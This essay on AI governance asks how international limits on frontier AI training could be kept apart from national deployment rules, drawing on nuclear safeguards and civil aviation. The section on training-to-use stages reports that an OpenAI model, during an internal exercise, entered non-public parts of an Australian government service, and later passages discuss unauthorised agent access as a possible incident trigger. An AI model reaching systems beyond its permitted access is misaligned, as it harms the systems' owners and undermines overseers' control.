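# Separating international limits on frontier AI from national regulation of AI deployment

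## International limits, national regulation and what separating them would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, and a dangerous one could cause harm far outside the country that produced it. Several proposals therefore call for an international body to limit the training of the most powerful models. Most people, however, encounter AI in products such as chatbots, tools that sort job applications and programs that read X-rays. Countries regulate such products differently, and few want to give up that power, so the proposals apply the international limit to frontier training and leave each country to decide how companies may sell and use AI at home.

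Whether international limits and national regulation can be kept separate depends on how they are divided. The division could be by stage in a model's life, by enforcement task, or by which parties owe the obligations. A scheme that separates the two clearly in one of these ways can still mix them in another.

### From training to use

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that together turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets these numbers in stages. In the main stage, a developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words), and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token a little better. This takes thousands or tens of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The resulting model can continue almost any text fluently but follows instructions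 poorly. The developer then trains it further, which is called post-training. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of a model's skill at writing software, or at working as an agent that carries out many-step tasks on its own, comes from post-training.

Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, and it starts well before any public release. Developers test a new model and use it to work on their own software and research. This use by the developer, before or without any release, is internal deployment. Deployment in the ordinary sense means making the model available for use outside the developer, as a product, a service or downloadable weights. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take it back.

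The stages overlap. Staff may use a model while its post-training continues, and a developer may train a model further after putting it on the market. Harm can also occur before release. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Still, an American company's internal exercise had reached a foreign government's system without any sale or release.

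### Why proposals count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. A common rule of thumb puts it at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each token costs about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to work out the correction. Take a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Its training compute comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need more than 2,800 years for this; 20,000 such chips would need about 52 days.

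Inference skips the correction, so each token takes only about 2 × N operations. A 500-token answer from the same model takes roughly as many operations as one of those chips performs in one second. Inference can run across many sites and owners. A large training run, by contrast, usually needs many chips working closely together, a lot of electricity and a long time, all of which are hard to hide. The developer can also estimate the total number of operations before starting. Governments can therefore write a threshold (the number of FLOP at which a rule begins to apply) into an agreement before anyone knows what the resulting model will be able to do.

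A training-compute threshold is only a proxy for danger. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) cites estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. To the extent that this fall comes from better methods rather than cheaper chips, developers can train increasingly capable models below a fixed threshold. They can also gain capability by using more compute for inference, which the threshold doesn't count.

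### Five functions of enforcement

"Enforcing" a limit on training covers several jobs that different institutions could do. Suppose a group of states agrees that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Somebody has to set the rule: choose the number, decide whether post-training counts towards it, and provide for changing it. Somebody has to monitor compliance by gathering declarations, chip records or inspection reports and checking them against each other (verification, in the language of arms control). If the evidence points to a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, an authorised body has to make a formal ruling on whether a party has broken the rule. Others then have to respond by withdrawing rights under the agreement, cutting off chips or trade, imposing sanctions or, at the extreme, using force.

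The remaining function is national legislation. A treaty ordinarily binds states, so the company that owns the chips has no obligations under it until a domestic statute or licence imposes them and a domestic authority can penalise a breach. Some national involvement is therefore close to unavoidable, even in a scheme that makes the other four functions international.

Ho and colleagues divide the field similarly, into four functions of "international rulemaking and enforcement": setting norms and standards, supporting their implementation, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and data. They do not separately list ruling on a violation or responding to it. This omission matters because even perfect monitoring can change nothing if no one has authority to declare a breach or no one acts on the declaration. Ho and colleagues also group audits and licensing under monitoring,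 although an auditor reports on what a company has done and a licensing body decides what it may do. Governments may well accept foreign auditors but refuse foreign licensing.

### Three versions of the separation

Separation by subject puts training under international limits and leaves deployment to national regulation. This appeals because countries keep their own choices about privacy, speech, work and consumer protection. It requires a workable boundary between making a model and using it, but internal deployment and continued post-training are hard to classify as either.

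Under separation by function, an international body sets limits and rules on whether they have been violated. States do everything else, including licensing and punishing companies, and keep their monopoly on coercion. Monitoring fits this division awkwardly, because an international body that relies entirely on what states report about themselves may have little to rule on.

Separation by addressee means that the international body deals only with states, and national regulators deal with firms. International organisations already work largely this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), for example, audits national aviation authorities, which oversee the airlines. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a partial exception, because it also sends its own inspectors into nuclear plants. Separation by addressee appeals to companies because their trade secrets stay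 with a regulator at home.

A single design can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, an international agency might license every training run above 10²⁷ FLOP and fine companies that start without a licence, but have no authority over the finished model. It would be fully separate from national regulation by subject, because it never touches deployment. It would not be separate by function, because it licenses and punishes, or by addressee, because it deals with companies directly. Someone who says the agency intrudes on national sovereignty and someone who says it leaves national AI policy alone may therefore both be right.

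### OpenAI's 2023 proposal

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of the developer OpenAI put forward an early and influential version of the idea in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They suggested that the leading projects might agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. They also expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, by which they meant AI far more capable than even a system that matches humans in all areas. Any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would be subject to an international authority. They thought that tracking compute and energy use gave some hope that the plan could be implemented.

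According to the post, the authority should concentrate on existential risk and leave other issues, "such as defining what an AI should be allowed to say", to individual countries. The post also says that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below the threshold without licences or audits of this kind.

Yet the same authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and "place restrictions on degrees of deployment". Because the authority could restrict deployment, the proposal does not achieve separation by subject. Nor does it achieve separation by addressee, because the authority would act on any "effort" above the threshold, which in practice means a company or a project. The inspections and tests also go well beyond rules and rulings. OpenAI divided responsibility by level of danger, giving the international authority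 the most powerful systems and the gravest risks and leaving everything else to countries.

There is a reasonable case for giving the authority some control over deployment. Under OpenAI's plan, crossing the threshold triggers scrutiny but does not forbid the model. If a test then shows that a finished model is dangerous, someone must still decide who may use it and how, and an authority with power only over training could not act on what it found. Ho and colleagues argue more generally that both the development and the deployment of advanced AI can cause harm across borders. They also doubt that national regulation can manage the risks even within a state's own territory, since users there can access foreign models and be affected by accidents abroad.

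The drawback is that the matters reserved for individual countries become hard to keep entirely national. Suppose the authority finds that a model gives usable help with biological weapons and allows its release only if it refuses such requests. That restricts deployment, but it is also a rule about what an AI may say. OpenAI's exemption can probably survive for political or religious speech, where existential risk does not arise, but it cannot cover all speech. In the same post, OpenAI also calls for people around the world to decide democratically on the "bounds and defaults" of AI systems, which would seem to make part of the reserved matters international again. OpenAI says little about national law, only that companies could voluntarily adopt elements of the scheme and that individual countries could then implement it. It does not say what national regulators would do once the authority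 existed.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No international body appears to have the power to cap a frontier training run, inspect one or order a developer to stop. The closest equivalent is the European Commission's authority over general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, but this applies to companies that supply the EU market and is better understood as large-scale domestic regulation. Ho and colleagues found in 2023 that international bodies had begun to build consensus and draft standards, but that little oversight or certification had followed. The input controls they identified were US, Japanese and Dutch restrictions on exporting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Much of the control over inputs still comes from national laws with effects abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again and extended them to overseas data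 centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a much lighter arrangement between the United States and China. It consists of a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports these terms from a White House fact sheet. The White House calls the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese foreign ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue. As the two governments describe it, the arrangement includes no limit on training, no duty to declare training runs and no inspections.

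Even the scope of the incident channel is unsettled. Stephen Wu, an investor AFP consulted for The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text defines an incident (a stolen model, an intrusion, a market crash) and who is at each end of the channel. Specialists who spoke to the American broadcaster VOA gave different answers about what would count. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge expected the trigger to be an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had in mind serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson included deliberate attacks as well as accidents during research.

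Triolo added that both governments would first need domestic systems that oblige the large AI companies to report serious incidents, and only then could they agree on a threshold for telling each other. So even a hotline, which limits nobody, depends on national law, because a government cannot pass on a warning it never received. Gilad Abiri points out in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in Caixin, that notification also works only after something has gone wrong. He would have the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

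US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had moved some way in that direction. On 10 November he said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list this topic. If the exchange happens, US–China talks will have begun with release and incidents without covering the size of training runs, which is nearly the reverse of separation by subject.

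Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He has also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. An understanding between the two presidents could be consistent with both statements, but an international body with authority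 over American companies could hardly be.

China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, with US-China dialogue alongside it, according to a foreign ministry spokesperson quoted in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

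UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report on the start of the dialogue, said both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led the September round, and the two countries prepared for the November one through their trade consultations. The report was published before the planned date, and it remains unconfirmed whether the round took place and what, if anything, it produced.

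## The nuclear model: international inspection, national safety regulation

OpenAI has called for "something like an IAEA". In the nuclear field, governments had already divided responsibility between international and national authorities. IAEA inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, while national regulators license power plants and oversee their safety. Governments settled on this division only after failing to agree on a far more ambitious one.

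### Dangerous and safe activities in 1946

In early 1946 the US State Department asked a group of consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control atomic energy. They answered in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), also named after Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state. They started from the fact that atomic power and atomic bombs require largely the same work. If countries may all build atomic industries and merely promise not to make weapons, they can rely only on each other's promises.

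The consultants concluded unanimously that inspection could not provide security by itself. Inspectors would have to follow every stage from the mine to the weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. They would also need to understand the technology as well as the operators did, since the operators might be hiding something. By one estimate, a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check accounts, instruments and people, including the whereabouts of scientists and probably students. The consultants doubted that good scientists would take such a job, and they expected the prying into industrial secrets to be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others".

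*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gave most weight to rivalry between countries. A government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a motive to start a secret programme of its own, and inspection does not remove that motive. The report therefore proposed that an international agency own and run the dangerous activities itself. This would greatly simplify detection, because inspectors would not have to establish what a uranium mine's owner intends to do with the ore, as they must under ordinary inspection. Only the agency could open a mine, so any unauthorised mine would be a "red light" whatever its purpose.

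The plan separated dangerous activities from safe ones. The consultants counted an activity as dangerous if it solved any one of three problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, or turning these into a weapon. The plan assigned uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives to the agency. Countries and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine, operate small research reactors and, with some supervision, run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which contains isotopes that make it hard to use in a bomb. The consultants thought a country that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

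The safe activities would still depend on the dangerous ones, because only the agency's plants could make fuel for the safe reactors. Those plants would also generate about half of all atomic power. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warned that the line between the two "will not stay fixed", and it wanted the agency to do its own research so that it could redraw the line competently. The warning proved right about denaturing. In 1977 the US government disclosed that in 1962 it had successfully tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a large share of the isotopes that are unwanted in a bomb.

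Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, took a tougher version to the United Nations in June 1946. Under *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the international authority would own or manage the dangerous activities and license all the others, and national atomic authorities would be subordinate to it wherever its work required. Baruch also wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations, with no Security Council veto to protect violators. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that the automatic punishment went well beyond what the consultants had recommended. The consultants had come fairly close to a separation by subject, but Baruch's authority would have controlled both subjects and taken part in every function of enforcement.

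The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram that month from the US ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith. The United States would give up its bombs only once controls worked, while the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Baruch's plan won a majority in the UN's atomic energy commission in December 1946, but the Security Council never approved it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

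### How IAEA safeguards work

The IAEA, founded in 1957, uses the arrangement that the consultants had rejected, in which countries own and run their nuclear plants and international inspectors check on them. Since 1970 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has obliged every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The five members that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states have no such obligation, though each has voluntarily opened some civil plants to inspection.

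A state begins by declaring its nuclear material and the design of its facilities. It must also run a national accounting system, so that plant operators report to a domestic authority and this authority reports to the IAEA. At regular intervals the operator measures everything in the plant and compares the result with the books:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock).

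Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and then finds that it has 518 kg. Its records show 520 kg, so 2 kg is unaccounted for. Small discrepancies are normal, since instruments are imprecise and material sticks to pipes. IAEA inspectors weigh and sample some of the material themselves, and they use seals and cameras to monitor what happens between visits.

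To decide which discrepancies matter, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could possibly make a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below that level. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about a month. This is difficult at very large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone can't rule out the loss of a significant quantity at such a plant, so inspectors also rely heavily on cameras, seals and their own presence. The consultants had much the same worry about diffusion plants.

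If the IAEA's staff, the Secretariat, cannot resolve a problem, the Director General reports it to the Board of Governors, whose 35 member governments vote on whether a state is in non-compliance. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly, but it has considerable discretion over when to do so, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The Security Council can take binding measures only with nine votes in favour and no veto. The IAEA can withdraw its technical assistance or suspend a state's membership rights, but it cannot fine a company or close a plant.

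Under Article 19 of the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board may report a state if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, even without proof that anyone is building a bomb. A state therefore gains little legally by keeping inspectors out.

However, IAEA safeguards allow a state to produce as much enriched uranium as it likes, at any level of enrichment, provided that it declares the material and doesn't divert it. They are therefore a precedent more for monitoring an international limit on training compute than for the limit itself.

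### Plant safety and the Convention on Nuclear Safety

National regulators decide whether a reactor's cooling system is adequate and its staff competent. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, requires each party to have a regulator, license its civil nuclear power plants and enforce the licence conditions. Every three years, governments submit reports on how they are doing this, and the other parties read the reports and ask questions about them at a review meeting. No inspectorate checks the reports, and governments face no penalty for a bad one. The IAEA also sends safety experts to plants and regulators, but only when a government invites them.

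International rules on reactor safety are light even though accidents can cause harm across borders. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 spread radioactive material over much of Europe. Within months governments agreed on a duty to notify each other of such accidents, but each kept control over licensing its own reactors. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed a binding rule that new plants be designed to prevent long-term contamination of their surroundings. The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety could not agree on it and in 2015 adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Governments accepted foreign inspection to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but refused it for the safety of their own power stations. Cross-border harm alone therefore does not explain how they divided international from national authority.

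The split works because inspectors can measure nuclear material, whereas safety is a judgement about design, maintenance and management. An inspector can count fuel rods without assessing the emergency pumps, so the two authorities rarely interfere with each other. The number of sites is manageable, at roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide. It also helps that the parties are states, which already license every operator and can order it to admit inspectors.

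### Iraq and Euratom

The first serious failure involved places that Iraq had not declared. Iraq had a safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same site. Their routine work had been to check declared material, which revealed little about what Iraq had left out of its declarations.

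The IAEA Board approved the model Additional Protocol in 1997 in response. A state that accepts it also declares its uranium mines, its manufacture of enrichment equipment and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples that may reveal traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but it remains voluntary. The protocol extends international inspection well beyond nuclear material to ordinary industry, such as a workshop that makes centrifuge parts. A body that monitored AI training would have the same difficulty detecting undeclared work if it could visit only the data centres that states chose to declare.

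The European Union also departed from the separation by addressee. The Euratom treaty of 1957 lets the European Commission send its own inspectors to nuclear operators and punish the operators directly. The Commission can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put a company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material. In 1990 it put a German fuel manufacturer, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under administration for breaching the safeguards rules. The treaty also slightly resembles the 1946 plans in that it makes the Community the legal owner of special fissile materials, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, although operators keep the right to use them.

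Euratom shows that states can accept an international body with power over companies, but its founding members were a small group of close partners that were also building a common market and a common court. The treaty exempts material for defence purposes from inspection. National regulators in the EU still license reactors, although EU directives now give them common safety rules. Euratom therefore largely keeps international inspection separate from national safety regulation, even though its inspection rules apply directly to companies.

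### Iran, 2002–2026

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran replied that its safeguards agreement did not yet oblige it to declare Natanz, since the version then in force required design information only six months before nuclear material arrived. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter version, modified Code 3.1, which requires a declaration as soon as a government decides to build. Iran later stopped applying modified Code 3.1, and the IAEA says it had no right to do so unilaterally. Iran also signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily until February 2006 (IAEA, 2025).

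The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that the Council then required Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed successive rounds of sanctions when it refused. A 2015 deal between Iran and six powers, including the United States and China, suspended these sanctions. In return, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep a stockpile of no more than 300 kg. The governments negotiated these limits, and the IAEA only monitored them. They are probably the closest nuclear parallel to a cap on training compute.

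The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had resumed applying under the deal. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* cites IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% by June 2025. At 60%, this would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

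In its resolution of 12 June, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared sites. The finding was not based on Iran's enrichment level. The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to DW; Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The Board also found that the IAEA could not verify the absence of diversion, but it postponed its report to the Security Council.

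Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. This account comes from a later IAEA report, as published in Persian by the Iranian news site Tabnak. The Security Council had authorised none of the strikes, which left the inspectors without access to the most important facilities.

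UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 through a mechanism in the 2015 nuclear deal that reversed the effect of the veto. Once a party complained, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could block that vote. Russia and China do not accept the result. Earlier that month, Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. By 19 November, inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that had not been attacked, Director General Rafael Grossi told the IAEA Board (IAEA, 2025). The next day the Board passed another resolution criticising Iran, which responded by cancelling the Cairo agreement (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

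A new war broke out on 28 February 2026. Grossi told the Board in June that all inspections in the field had stopped in February and that only one had taken place since, at the Bushehr power plant. By then the IAEA had been unable to verify the highly enriched uranium for almost a year (IAEA, 2026). On 10 June the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand complete information and access (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026).

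The IAEA Board of Governors voted to report Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, almost fifteen months after the original finding. The UK government (2026) said the vote came late because Iran had repeatedly been given more time. Russia and China voted against and said that the decision had no legal basis, so new measures by the Council are unlikely. The same step led to sanctions in 2006 under the same Statute, but relations among the Council's permanent members have changed since then.

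Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September but have had no access to other facilities. In a 13 November report, the IAEA encouraged Iran to consider "incremental steps" that would allow inspectors back, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA still cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material, but this is not evidence that it has.

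### Belfield's International AI Agency

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) is the most explicit attempt to apply this model to AI. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, starts with national regulators, who would use a threshold of training compute (10²⁶ FLOP at the time) to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Developers would first have to notify their government of planned training runs, and later submit a risk assessment or even obtain approval. They would also have to protect their model weights against theft. Large data centres would report on their use to auditors, who might send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late response could mean that a chip is being used for an undeclared run. Finally, regulators could use independent tests to decide whether a developer may release a model.

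An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national regimes. Like the IAEA, it would aim both to spread the technology's benefits and to guard against its dangers. Belfield proposes building it gradually from government AI safety institutes and international summits. It would first evaluate models, then monitor compliance with agreed safeguards, and only after that try out inspections of data centres.

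A "Secure Chips Agreement" would put pressure on states by barring them from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. This is jurisdictional certification, since the agency approves a country's regulatory system and national regulators deal with the companies. It preserves the separation by addressee, at least until inspections of data centres begin. Exporting states would withhold the chips, so response measures would also remain outside the agency.

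The separation by subject is less secure. If certification covered every part of Belfield's national regimes, it would also cover the rules on release. A country could then lose access to chips because it let companies deploy models without adequate tests, even if every training run on its territory followed the rules. The agency could avoid this by certifying only the rules on training, security and reporting. Governments that want to keep deployment rules national would have to write that restriction into the agreement.

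Belfield describes the path as incremental, with existing national rules as its first steps. Donald Trump later revoked one of these, the American executive order with the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, in January 2025. Belfield also considers a joint frontier AI project of the United States and its allies, which would bring training runs together in secure facilities. In this respect it resembles the agency proposed in 1946, but it would exclude rivals, and the consultants had regarded rivalry as the central problem.

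### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

The most common objection is that compute is not a material. Plutonium persists, so an inspector who misses it this year may find it the next. The operations in a training run are over once the chips have performed them, and anyone who obtains the resulting weights can copy them. Belfield replies that the physical side of frontier AI is in some ways easier to control than nuclear technology. Regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies, and many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' control list. This is a good argument for counting chips, but determining what they have computed is a separate technical problem. Belfield also concedes that the case weakens if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to reach the same capability with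 much less compute.

A related objection is that the 25 kg figure for uranium-235 reflects the physics of a bomb, while no law of nature makes a model dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP. This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. Some physicists have long argued that the IAEA's significant quantities are too large, because a skilled designer needs less material. The consultants of 1946 expected the line they drew to need revision and gave the agency the research staff to revise it. An AI agency would also need to be able to revise its threshold, and would have to do so far more often.

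Safeguards also assume that peaceful and military uses diverge at some point, so that an inspector can catch material being diverted from peaceful use. A frontier model has no such point, because the same model that helps a company's chemist may help a poisoner without anyone diverting anything. The best answer to this problem comes from the 1946 plans, not from the IAEA. A flat cap on training works like their ban on private uranium mines, since any run above the cap is a violation, whatever the developer wants the model for. This advantage disappears once an authority permits some runs above the cap, as under OpenAI's plan, because exceeding it is then no longer proof of a violation.

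Forty years passed between the founding of the IAEA and the Additional Protocol, and Belfield accepts that the institutions he proposes may take "years or decades". He answers that governments can begin with partial steps and close the gaps later. That approach was tolerable for nuclear material because bomb programmes were slow and expensive. Whether it would work for AI depends on how quickly capabilities grow, and an agency that starts inspecting in its second decade may be too late.

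The political objection seems to me the hardest to answer. The NPT mainly restrains states that have no nuclear weapons, whereas a limit on frontier training would have to restrain the United States and China above all. Defenders of the analogy can point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases. But that was a bilateral agreement between rivals, without an international agency, and it ended in 2019. Belfield's chip agreement would put pressure on countries that import advanced chips, but little on the United States, whose companies design most of them. The United States would need another reason to accept the limit, most plausibly that it wanted China to accept the same one.

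## The aviation model: international audits of national regulators

Belfield's chip agreement relies on an agency that approves countries' regulation of AI and leaves the companies to their national regulators. Civil aviation has worked roughly this way for decades. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, writes safety standards for the national authorities that license pilots, airlines and aircraft in its 193 member states. It issues no licences itself and cannot ground an aircraft.

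### Standards, differences and certificates

ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, recognises every state's complete sovereignty over its airspace. An airline therefore needs permission from each country it flies to, and each could insist on examining the airline's aircraft and pilots for itself. Article 33 avoids this duplication by requiring states to accept the airworthiness certificates and crew licences issued by an aircraft's country of registration, provided that the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. China repeats this condition in its own aviation law, as Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) note in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, which proposes a similar system for AI.

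The ICAO Council, a body of 36 member states, adopts the standards by a two-thirds vote. They then take effect unless a majority of all ICAO members object. A state that finds a standard impracticable can depart from it by notifying ICAO of the difference, and ICAO then tells the other members. For an amended standard, the state has 60 days to give notice. Other countries need not accept certificates that fall below the minimum, so a country with a serious difference can lose its airlines' access to foreign airports.

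This is a sensible way to manage thousands of technical standards, most of which still work if a few countries depart from them. It would not work for a cap on training compute. If the United States could notify a difference and carry on training above the cap, China would have little reason to stay below it.

### How ICAO scores a national authority

For roughly its first fifty years, ICAO largely relied on states' own assurances that they met its standards. Since 1999 it has audited all of them under the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme. The auditors work through several hundred questions, which ICAO groups under eight "critical elements" of safety oversight. Five are the foundations of a regulator: aviation legislation, detailed operating regulations, an authority with enough power and money, qualified technical staff, and guidance and tools for them. The other three cover how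 the regulator licenses and certifies, monitors licence holders, and gets safety problems fixed.

A country's score, its "effective implementation", is the share of applicable questions that the auditors mark as satisfactory. ICAO calculates the same figure for each element, so a country might score 95% for legislation and 50% for surveillance. It publishes the results. For the worst problems, it can declare a "significant safety concern", meaning the country may be unable to oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft or air traffic services properly. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and the country resolved its safety concern.

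The percentage measures how complete an oversight system is. It is less informative about how well the regulator judges difficult cases, because a question about whether inspectors have a manual counts as much as one about whether they follow it. To find out more, auditors look through the regulator's files and may visit an airline to check that inspections took place.

### Market access as the penalty

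A poor audit result does little more than embarrass a country unless other countries act on it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed foreign regulators against ICAO standards since 1992, and it places each country in Category 1 (compliant) or Category 2 (non-compliant). Trager and colleagues note that the FAA can keep the airlines of a non-compliant country out of the United States, but the usual penalty is milder. Airlines from a Category 2 country may continue their existing US flights but cannot add new ones, and American airlines may not sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. Mexico's airlines could not open new US routes while the country was in Category 2, from May 2021 to September 2023.

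The European Union has kept a public list of banned airlines since 2006. The European Commission can ban a single airline, or every airline certified by a national authority in which the Commission has lost confidence. It banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007 and lifted the last of those bans only in 2018. Individual governments can act much faster. Trager and colleagues give the example of the United Kingdom, which stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in 2015 after a Russian charter flight from the airport crashed in the Sinai desert. Other countries may follow such a decision, while ICAO investigates and suggests improvements.

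Of the five functions of enforcement, ICAO handles setting standards and monitoring regulators, while states handle the response by closing their markets. The FAA and the Commission make their own judgements, so a country can do reasonably well in ICAO's audit and still lose access. States with large markets have the most influence, whether or not they have the best regulators.

### The MH17 ruling

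Under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, a state can also ask the ICAO Council to decide whether another state has broken the treaty, and the loser can appeal to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The Council did not decide the merits of any such case until 2025.

The case concerned Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a surface-to-air missile brought down over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands filed a complaint against Russia in March 2022. Russia withdrew from the proceedings in June 2024, saying that it did not recognise ICAO's jurisdiction, according to Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines* (2025). On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that Russia had breached Article 3 bis, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.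 ICAO said this was the first decision of its kind in its history.

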